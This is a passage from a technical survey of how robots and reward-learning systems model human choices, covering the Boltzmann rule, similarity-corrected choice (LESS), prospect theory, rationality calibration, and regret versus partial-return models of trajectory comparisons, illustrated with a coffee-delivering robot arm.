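Here e(c) is the part that only the person knows. The usual assumption is that each e(c) is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme-value distribution, with scale σ. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, so the probability of choosing Route B over Route A is

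P(B) = P(e(A) − e(B) < R(B) − R(A)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)) / σ))

With more options, the same assumption gives the probability of choosing c as exp(R(c)/σ) / Σ exp(R(c′)/σ), which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. A careful owner with σ = 1 takes B over A 95% of the time. On the other 5% of mornings, something the robot cannot see, such as a train to catch, outweighs B's 3-point advantage.

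The two accounts differ on whether extra routes help the owner. If only Route B is available, the careful owner gets −2. If the robot also offers Routes A and C, and β is 1, the satisficing owner's average falls to −2.36 because they sometimes pick a worse route by mistake. The random-utility owner's average rises to −1.65 because they leave Route B only on days when another route suits them better. The two owners' choices look identical, but a robot that overrode a choice of Route A would help the satisficing owner and annoy the random-utility owner.

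Rawat and Rust trace the same difference through the research literature. In economic models, the entropy term equals the average value of the reasons that the researcher cannot observe. In inverse reinforcement learning, it acts as a direct taste for unpredictable behaviour, which they see no clear economic reason for people to have. They also describe a third interpretation, which Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015. Learning about the options takes effort, entropy measures that effort, and a person who gathers the right amount of information ends up choosing by the same formula. An owner who only glanced at the table would fit this description. The result covers a single decision, so a sequence of decisions would require a model of what the person learns along the way.

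All three accounts imply that people choose the worse option less often when it is much worse. Some data on human choices support this. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) re-analysed the choices of 221 people who judged which cage a sample came from. In an older model, people guessed at random 38% of the time and otherwise reasoned perfectly. A logit model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, fitted significantly better with the same number of parameters. The older model did worst on the easy cases, where it still had people guessing at the same rate.

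### What happens when the robot adds an option

Under the Boltzmann rule, adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, as Luce's axiom requires, because the denominator cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · (R(a) − R(b)))

This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is convenient because the robot needs only one score per option, which it can reuse in any choice set.

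It also creates the duplicates problem. Suppose the arm can pass the laptop on the left or the right, and the owner likes both equally. Each path has a probability of 0.5. Now add two more paths on the right, each about a centimetre from the first. The rule treats all four paths as separate options and gives each 0.25, so the probability of going left falls by half even though the left path hasn't changed.

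In the random utility model, the error comes from assuming that the draws are independent. If the owner has a hidden reason to go right this morning, such as a full glass on the left, that reason favours all three right-hand paths. If those paths shared a single draw, the left path would keep its probability of 0.5.

Robots run into this problem all the time because trajectories form a continuum. Any path has endless slight variations, and these are rarely spread evenly. For example, many more paths fit through the open side of the table than through a narrow gap between the laptop and a wall.

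Testing the property on people is complicated because a group can violate it even when each member obeys it. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and hurried owners, all choosing by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. When only Routes A and B are available, 46% take A and 54% take B. With Route C added, 45% take A and 41% take B, so A becomes more popular than B. This happens because nearly everyone who switches to C is a careful owner who would otherwise have taken B.

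Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) checked for this explanation in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*. They ran two online surveys that asked which of several foods was most similar to a target food. One survey used sets of options designed to provoke violations, and the other drew its options at random from the same 100 foods. People violated independence significantly in both surveys, and to a similar degree. The respondents also appeared to be a homogeneous group, so the likely cause was that the other foods on offer changed how people judged each one. These were judgements of similarity, not preferences between robot motions, but they suggest that violations also occur in sets of options that weren't designed to produce them.

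People can also violate independence in the opposite direction from the duplicates problem. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), an economics paper, proposes that people who face a hard comparison rely on easier ones. An owner may struggle to weigh an extra metre against a laptop's safety, but can see immediately that Route B's 2-metre detour is better than Route C's 3-metre one. Adding Route C could then make Route B more popular relative to Route A. Marketing researchers call an option like Route C a decoy.

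### Counting similar paths together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, modified the Boltzmann rule to deal with near-copies. Their model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It builds on the attribute rule of the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, in which a person first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it:

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] · [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

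The outer sum covers the attributes x that option o has. w(x) is how desirable attribute x is, and s(x, o) is usually 1 if option o has the attribute and 0 if it does not. If two cars are both green, for example, they share the probability of choosing green.

Bobu and colleagues applied this to trajectories in two steps. They first treated a trajectory's complete list of feature values, φ(ξ), as its only attribute, with desirability exp(R). Trajectories with exactly the same features then share the probability of a single option. But two real trajectories almost never match exactly, so they replaced the yes-or-no s with a similarity that fades with distance:

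s(φ(ξ), ξ′) ∝ exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Adding up a trajectory's similarity to all the others gives the density of options around it, and LESS divides by this density:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

In the example with one path on the left and three on the right, the left path has a density of 1. If the right-hand paths are practically identical, each has a density of 3. The left path gets a weight of 1 and the right-hand paths get a third each, so the probability of going left stays at 0.5. If the right-hand paths are only half similar, each has a density of 2, and the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. A very small or very large h would give every path the same density, making LESS equivalent to the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues set h automatically, using the value that best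 describes the spread of a sample of trajectories.

The researchers tested the model's predictions on 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% of them chose left. This measured how much people liked each side, whatever their reasons. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

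This is good evidence against treating near-copies as separate options, but weaker evidence for LESS. With only 37 people, 41% is also compatible with a model that partly corrects for similarity. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted. LESS also wouldn't predict a decoy effect, because adding a path similar to Route B can only lower the probability of choosing B.

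Bobu and colleagues then tested whether a better model of choice leads to better inference. In a simulated grid world with two objects, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and another 1,200 from the Boltzmann rule, and used both models to infer the reward from each set. Each model was significantly better at inferring rewards from the demonstrations it had generated. The simulation shows that the choice of model matters, but the evidence about which model people resemble comes from the online study.

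The simulations also showed that a robot using the Boltzmann rule learns too little from demonstrations with many similar alternatives, which inflate the rule's denominator, and too much from demonstrations with few. In one case, some demonstrations kept away from both objects and two others passed close to the lower one. With LESS, the robot remained unsure whether the person wanted to avoid both objects. With the Boltzmann rule, it practically ignored the two demonstrations that passed close, because they had more similar alternatives, and became confident that the person wanted to avoid both. This happened to be correct, but the robot would have been just as confident in the wrong answer if the other demonstrations had been the ones with more similar alternatives.

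Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee mug. In separate tasks, participants had to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from themselves. The researchers did not know the participants' true reward functions, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy, checking how much the inferred reward changed when the robot compared a demonstration with different random samples of possible paths. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000, where the results did not differ. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task but not in the task of avoiding the person.

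When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations to infer what the average person wanted, the Boltzmann rule became the more consistent one. They think this is because a larger set is likely to include a few demonstrations with hardly any neighbours. These dominate the Boltzmann inference, so it reaches much the same answer whatever the sample. The study could not establish which model was more accurate, since a consistent inference can still be wrong. Its results favour LESS for a robot that learns from a single demonstration and can compare it with only a few alternatives.

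Near-copies can also distort what a robot learns from comparisons, even though each comparison has only two options. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang studied this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) for language models, where one reward function has to represent many people who compare pairs of answers. With enough comparisons from a single person who follows the Boltzmann rule, the standard method recovers the right rewards. When people differ, it ranks each option by how often it wins on average, so adding near-copies of one rival changes the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that giving less weight to options with many near-copies keeps the learned reward stable when more are added. A robot that learned from several households could have the same problem if its planner kept producing small variations on one route.

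### Rare accidents

A path over the laptop may or may not end in a spill. When an outcome is uncertain, the standard model uses the expected utility, which is the average reward weighted by probability. People often depart from this model. For example, many prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble pays $104 on average.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes such choices with two adjustments. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more:

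v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses

People also treat small probabilities as larger than they are. One common formula for this is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ below 1. With γ = 0.69, a 1% chance counts as 5.7% and a 50% chance counts as 46%.

A robot that ignores this can mistake an attitude to risk for a preference about outcomes. The careful owner in the two-route example subtracts 2 points for a path over the laptop. Suppose each such trip has a 1% chance of a spill. An owner who weighs probabilities accurately would subtract 2 points if they valued a spill at −200 points. An owner who treats 1% as 5.7% would do the same if they valued a spill at only −35 points, leaving aside the adjustment for losses. The two owners make identical choices until a fault in the arm raises the chance of a spill to 50%. The accurate owner would then accept up to 100 extra metres to avoid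 the laptop, and the other owner only about 16.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) found this kind of behaviour in people. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. A model based on prospect theory reproduced these choices much more closely than the Boltzmann rule did. The two models did equally well when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which made stopping better on average.

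In another task, people and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people who took part online preferred the stable tower. The Boltzmann rule cannot reproduce this preference for any β of zero or more, because it never gives the option with the lower expected reward a probability above one half. Ten people then built towers with a real arm and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. They finished faster when the arm used the risk-aware model, because the arm and the person reached for the same cup less often.

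These results need two qualifications. Kwon and colleagues measured how well each model reproduced the choices they had fitted it to, which favours prospect theory because it has more parameters. They also gave people options with similar expected rewards. When they made the gap in expected reward large in the driving task, people took the better option 93% of the time.

A later pilot study with physical contact gave a less clear result. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people decided whether to compensate for a robot's disturbances, which occurred with five different probabilities. Prospect theory fitted each person's choices about as well as a purely statistical model, with the advantage that its parameters had a psychological meaning.

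In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much a robot loses by assuming the wrong attitude to risk. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Each of the robot's seven possible actions could lead to a range of outcomes, which they estimated from 50 simulated runs. Artificial users compared pairs of actions, and two learners estimated the users' reward functions from their choices. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the reward weights and the parameters of prospect theory together.

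When the artificial users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner chose much better actions in new scenes and kept improving as it saw more comparisons, while the simpler learner's error stayed higher. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did best because the prospect-theory learner had extra parameters and needed more data. Tung and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They repeated each simulation only five times and tested no people. The simulations show that a mismatch between the learner's model and the user's choices can lead to worse actions, and that more data may not fix this. They don't show whether people who compare robot motions overweight collisions as strongly as the artificial users did. For the stronger of the two risk profiles, Tung and colleagues deliberately exaggerated Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

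### How reliable is the person?

Even if the Boltzmann rule has the right form, the robot still needs a value for β. Researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of behaviour. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for combining several kinds of feedback, used simulated people with a β set by hand for each kind of feedback.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β by calibration. They gave a person a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and found the β that made that feedback most probable. At that β, the model's average reward equals the average reward of the person's choices. For example, suppose someone plays the careful owner and takes Route B seven times and Route C three times. Their average reward is −2.3, which corresponds to a β of about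 1.2. The reward must be known because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward.

Overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. If a careful owner takes Route A once by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 0.2 will put the odds that the owner is hurried at about 2 to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 25 to 1, and at β = 5 they are more than 3 million to 1. Underestimating β mainly makes the robot learn more slowly. At β = 0.2, it would have to see the owner take Route B about six times to become as confident as it would after one such choice at β = 1.

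Ghosal and colleagues support this by proving that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices at any β. This second claim is not always true. A careful owner who never errs picks Route B over Route C, but the previous section showed that this choice is slightly stronger evidence of a hurried owner. A low β is therefore a sensible precaution against mistakes, but the robot may still infer the wrong reward function.

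In grid-world simulations, Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β with five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When the simulated people were very unreliable, a robot using the calibrated β inferred rewards much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

Reliability also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulation, where people never made mistakes, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at both. Someone giving a demonstration can choose any path, including many that reveal nothing about their preferences, and an erratic person often chooses one of those. With a comparison, the robot can choose two paths that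 differ in a useful way.

People are probably less reliable when giving demonstrations than when making comparisons, because moving a seven-jointed arm takes more skill than choosing between two animations. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who demonstrated paths using slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting a separate β for each kind of feedback improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request, because it could avoid relying on clumsy demonstrations. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers had made the demonstrations difficult on purpose. It is also unclear how to calibrate β at home, where nobody can give the owner a known reward function and ask them to act on it.

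Other researchers vary β more finely. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature. A feature that the person neglected gets a low β in the first demonstrations and a high one in later demonstrations that focus on it. They tuned both values on simulated feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each comparison, depending on how reliable the answer is likely to be. The method is for language models, but a robot could use the same idea to give less weight to answers about animations that are hard to tell apart.

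*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people can split nearly 50–50 between two options they value very differently if the difference is hard to notice. For example, two animations might look almost identical even though in one of them the robot carries the cup over the laptop's keyboard. With a fixed β, the robot would conclude from the split that the keyboard hardly matters.

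Comparisons among three or more options can sometimes expose this problem. Under the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around any loop:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] + ln [P(B over C) / P(C over B)] + ln [P(C over A) / P(A over C)] = 0

If people choose B over A by 3 to 1 and C over B by 2 to 1, the standard model predicts that they will choose C over A by 6 to 1. If they split evenly between A and C instead, no reward function can reproduce all three results, and the robot can treat the mismatch as evidence that people missed something in at least one pair. Comparing the results this way cannot reveal a difference that people overlook in every pair.

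### Can a wrong model still be good enough?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that noise is a poor description of human error. People overweight losses, respond to how a question is worded and rely on rules of thumb, so their errors tend to go in particular directions. Adding known biases to the model one by one may not solve the problem, because the model could still leave out an important one.

The case for keeping the simple model is that a robot can sometimes get a useful estimate of the reward from it even when it is wrong about how people choose. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had biases that the robot did not know about. Calibrating β helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, because a low β made the robot treat their strange choices as weak evidence. Calibration did not help when people were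 too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, because the best β varied from one reward function to another and a value calibrated on one task did not carry over to the next. Even where calibration helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

More realistic models can also make people's preferences harder to identify. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) compared several models on data from human choices. Some allowed for limits on people's reasoning and fitted certain people's choices perfectly. But for all except a few people, an approximate fit of the ordinary rational-choice model gave more specific information about what was good for them. A flexible model can often explain the same choices with many different preferences, and a robot still has to act on one of them or find a compromise.

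A precise estimate can still be wrong. For the owner who treats a 1% risk as 5.7%, the expected-utility model fits every choice at that level of risk, but its single estimate of the harm from a spill is 200 points, when the true figure is 35. As long as the risk stays at 1%, the robot will still take exactly the routes this owner would have chosen.

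## What are people judging when they compare two robot trajectories?

So far, each comparison between trajectories has covered a complete delivery. Learning systems often use shorter comparisons, in which a person sees two clips, each a few steps long, and chooses the better one. A choice between clips shows more precisely what the person liked than a choice between whole deliveries. But a clip ends before the task does, so the person may also be thinking about what would happen next.

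The Boltzmann rule, again with β = 1, gives the probability of each answer once every clip has a score. Researchers disagree about what the score should include.

### Four ways to score a clip

Every proposal uses r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. Most also use the value of a state, the total reward still to come from there. V*(s) is the value if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the value if the robot takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards.

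Most research on learning from comparisons has assumed that people judge a clip by its partial return, the total reward inside the clip, and new work still does. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for the reasons behind their choices but scores a clip by adding up a reward for each step.

Regret measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones. Each step adds V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is 0 for the best action and positive for any other. A person who judges by regret prefers the clip with less of it.

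Change in expected return is the reward inside the clip plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. Bootstrapped return is the reward inside the clip plus V(s), the person's possibly mistaken estimate of the reward that will follow the last state.

Suppose the arm has already passed the laptop and is 1.5 metres from the careful owner. As before, each metre travelled subtracts a point and a delivery adds 3, so the arm's position is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. In the Approach clip, the arm moves a metre towards the owner, ending half a metre away. In the Retreat clip, the arm moves a metre back, ending 2.5 metres away, and drops a stray spoon into a tray, which the owner values at half a point. Approach ends in a state worth 2.5, and Retreat ends in a state worth 0.5.

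| Model | Score of a clip | Approach | Retreat | Probability of choosing Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Regret | −Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] | 0 | −1.5 | 82% |
| Change in expected return | Σ r(s, a) + V*(last) − V*(first) | 0 | −1.5 | 82% |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(last) | 1.5 | 0 | 82% |

Under partial return, the owner would usually choose the clip where the coffee gets further away, because the spoon is the only good thing that happens in either clip. The other three models agree with one another here because the owner's estimates are accurate, both clips start in the same state, and nothing depends on chance.

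Regret and change in expected return can favour different trajectories when outcomes depend on chance. For the owner who values a spill at −200 points, a 1% chance of a spill on the direct path over the laptop makes the detour better by one point on average. Suppose this owner compares a complete direct delivery in which nothing spilled with a complete detour. An owner who judges by regret picks the detour 73% of the time, because the direct path was still the worse decision. An owner who judges by change in expected return picks the detour only 27% of the time, because the direct path was a metre shorter and the laptop stayed dry.

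If two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, all four models predict the same answer. This is why the choice of model did not matter for the routes in earlier sections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's answers and compares full trajectories, because labelling short clips by partial return does not match human judgments. However, the learner then has to work out which part of a long trajectory led to the preference.

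### What unlimited comparisons reveal under each model

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and asked what a robot could learn from people who followed it exactly. They assumed the robot had unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips of a given length. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that fits those answers leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This is a looser standard than recovering the exact reward.

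Their proof that regret passes starts from the fact that regret is never negative, and is 0 exactly when every action in the clip was the best available. The clips people rank highest are therefore those with only best actions. Together these clips show which actions are best in every state, which determines the best behaviour. Any other reward function that predicts the same answers must rank the same clips highest, so it leads to the same behaviour. The proof holds even if people sometimes answer by mistake, as long as they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time.

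Partial return can fail in several ways, the first of which involves risk. Suppose a robot can choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some points and losing 10. A person who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake will rank the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip third. The ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 points or 11, but the gamble is only worth taking if it is 11. If people make mistakes at exactly the rates the Boltzmann rule implies, the robot can work out the win's value from those rates. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a precise pattern of errors an undesirable crutch.

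A second failure occurs even with such errors. If two clips each last three steps, adding 2 points to the reward for every step adds 6 points to both, so no answer changes. But if the true reward is −1 per step until the coffee arrives, the shifted reward is +1 per step, and a robot that maximises it will carry the cup around for as long as it can. As a stopgap, Knox and colleagues include clips in which the task ends early and fix the reward after the end at 0. This assumes that people place no value on the time after a delivery, which may be false if the arm could use that time to wash dishes.

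Under partial return, a single-step clip contains no information about the discount factor because it has no later reward to discount. Regret avoids this problem because the value of the next state includes the discount.

To compute regret, a robot has to find the best behaviour under every reward function it considers, which means solving a new planning problem for each one. Knox and colleagues approximated this by preparing 70 policies in advance and using whichever did best under each reward function. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this assumption could fail in complicated environments, and proposes a score between partial return and regret.

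### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues then tested which model describes real people. Participants recruited online learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip, and each move cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers.

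The researchers had taught everyone the reward function, so they could calculate each model's predictions and measure its loss, where lower is better. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57% every time, and a loss of 0.62 is equivalent to about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The researchers had also picked many of the pairs because the two models made different predictions for them, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary clips.

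A more flexible model puts separate weights on the reward inside the clip, the value of the last state and the value of the first. Partial return corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, bootstrapped return with accurate value estimates to 1, 1 and 0, and regret to 1, 1 and −1. The weights that best fit people's choices were 1, 0.94 and −0.53, about midway between bootstrapped return and regret. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it collected on the way, but they corrected for only about half the value of its starting position.

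The choice of model also affected the driving. The researchers split the answers into training sets of different sizes, used each model to learn a reward function from each set, and planned the best route under that function. With about 20 to 90 answers per set, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model did. Both models always led to near-perfect driving when sets had about 180 answers or more.

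However, partial return achieved that result only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance. This batch included clips in which the trip ended early. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, partial return scored −12.7 without the early-ending clips because of the constant-shift problem, while regret scored 0.999.

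The study is a limited test of what people do at home. Participants judged by a reward function they had just learned, not by their own preferences. The researchers also kept only about a third of them. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and people who understand a task well are probably better at this. However, the researchers deliberately built a map on which the best move was usually hard to see.

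### Why partial return often works anyway

Systems that assume people judge by partial return perform well, which is puzzling if people don't judge that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what such a system learns from people who judge by regret. The system fits a number to each step so that the totals explain people's choices. These numbers are the advantages, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which are the negative of each step's regret, but the system treats them as rewards.

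In the coffee example, the step in Approach would get 0 and the step in Retreat −1.5. A robot that maximised these numbers would go straight to the owner, as it should. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a plan can total at most 0, and only by taking the best action every time. The robot doesn't have to plan ahead, because the best action is the one with the highest number in its current state.

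Errors in the estimates cause the trouble. If the best action in some states is estimated at +0.1 instead of 0, a loop of such actions could earn a little reward on every lap, and the robot might circle indefinitely. It is safer to treat the estimates as advantages and take the action with the highest one in each state.

*PAWS* (2026), which adopts the regret model, identifies another weakness, which is that people's answers constrain only a clip's total advantage. If two steps have a total advantage of −1.5, the first step might account for all of it, or the second, or each for half. Most methods still use estimates for individual steps when they train the robot. PAWS applies its estimates to whole clips during training as well, so it never relies on step values that the answers did not determine.

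These results favour regret as a description of people but do not make it the safer assumption for a robot. Knox and colleagues (2022) also simulated answers with one model and learned from them using the other. Assuming partial return when the answers followed regret did less damage than the reverse.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret and change in expected return both use V*, the true value of a state, but a person can only use what they believe that value to be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this makes regret unreliable whenever people misunderstand how the robot or its surroundings work. This is a practical problem because people often want a robot's help with the tasks they understand least.

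Suppose the careful owner thinks the arm can swing all the way round its base and reach them from the other side, when in fact a joint stops it. To this owner, Retreat seems to end only half a metre away, in a state worth 2.5, so its bootstrapped return is 2, against 1.5 for Approach. The owner picks Retreat 62% of the time. A robot that assumes the owner is judging regret and knows about the joint has to explain this choice by what the owner wants, and may wrongly infer that they like to see the cup move backwards.

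A robot that assumes people judge by bootstrapped return infers both the reward r and the owner's estimates V from the answers. It can tell them apart because r counts at every step, while V counts only once, for the last state. If the owner likes clips that end behind the base but doesn't favor clips that only pass through there, they must value that position for what they expect to happen next. The robot can then discard V, keep r and plan with its own knowledge of the joint.

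Marklund and Van Roy support this with a theorem that rests on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences among complete, endless futures. The second is that the person has some picture of how events continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they picture for the first to the one they picture for the second. The picture can be wrong, but the effects of any one clip must eventually wear off in it.

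From these axioms they prove that some pair of r and V explains all the person's choices between clips, and that in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does. The second result is the important one because it means the robot can learn a usable r without finding the right V.

The constant-shift problem matters little here. The r in the proof differs from the original reward by a constant, the average reward in the person's imagined future. When every future is endless, adding the same amount to every step doesn't change their ranking. To fit a coffee delivery into this scheme, a modeller would treat "delivered" as a permanent state with its own reward.

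A test of the idea used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. The two made different choices, but the robot recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is more than any owner would answer about a kitchen. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's estimate V then cancels out. A robot that chooses its own queries could use such pairs whichever model it assumes about the future.

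Bootstrapped return also works for some other ways of judging. It includes partial return as the special case where V is 0 everywhere, so it still works if people ignore the future. If people judge by regret and their beliefs are correct, the robot learns advantages, which lead to the right behaviour in that environment. But if their beliefs are false, bootstrapped return fails, as do the other models. The van study suggests that this case matters, since participants gave some weight to the starting state, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from those answers, and regret did as well as or better than an accurate bootstrapped return at every amount of data. Marklund and Van Roy, who did not test their model on people, note that a term for the starting state would be easy to add.

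A robot that ignores anticipation can badly misjudge what a person wants. Someone comparing chess clips may often choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen, even though they only want to win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model to separate rewards realised in a clip from rewards that the person only anticipates. A robot that assumed partial return would treat both as part of the goal, and could learn to pursue capturing queens as an end in itself.

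### Getting people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tries to make people fit a model, whereas the work described so far tries to find a model that fits people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training a system on people's judgments. The researchers used the delivery game again and changed what participants saw or learned before they answered.

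In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret. Calculating these scores requires the true reward function, so the experiment shows only how far people can be influenced. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised on examples, with feedback on which answers were correct. In a follow-up, they learned the method in the delivery game and then used it in a new spaceship game. The simplest experiment changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A last version added tunnels that sent the van to a random place.

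The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target model's favourite clip.

| Change | Target model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Scores on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
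| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the scores and training people both had large effects, but the new questions had a clear effect only for partial return. Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because people's untrained answers already matched regret better than partial return in every experiment that compared the two, which agrees with the earlier van study.

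Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests counted individual answers, about 50 from each person, so they probably overstate how sure we can be that the effects would appear in other people. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 33 of 60 in the experiment that changed the question.

When people's answers agreed more closely with a preference model, the learned reward function was not always better. People trained in partial return followed it well, but the reward functions learned from their answers often led to poor driving. Their comparisons included too few clips in which the trip ended early, so the answers were not enough to rule out a constant shift in the reward. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons with such clips, the driving improved.

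Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people turn their preferences into answers without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments cannot fully test whether they achieved this, because the researchers gave every participant a reward function to work from. The responses suggest that people can follow a rule without endorsing it. Participants rated how often they agreed that the clip with the higher score was better, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained in partial return averaged 4.2, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3.

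Whether this measures preferences or shapes them depends on how the robot uses the answers. An owner who is asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and picks Retreat has answered correctly, and a robot that interprets the answer as a report on that one metre learns how much the spoon is worth. If the robot instead interprets it as a request for more clips like Retreat, the wording of the question has led it to infer a preference the owner does not have. Training with feedback carries a greater risk, because it tells people which answers are right. If the rule omits something they care about, such as a near miss with the laptop, they may learn to ignore it when they answer. The ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", is not neutral either, because people still have to decide whether to judge the outcome, the decision or the prospects, and the robot does not know which they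 chose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately asking more than one kind of question. Suppose an owner subtracts one point for each metre of delay, and the robot can take either a direct path with a 1% chance of a spill or a detour that is one metre longer. The owner ranks a direct delivery without a spill above the detour, and the detour above a delivery with a spill. This ranking of outcomes shows only that the owner subtracts more than one point for a spill. If the owner also says that the detour is the better decision, they must subtract more than 100 points for a spill.

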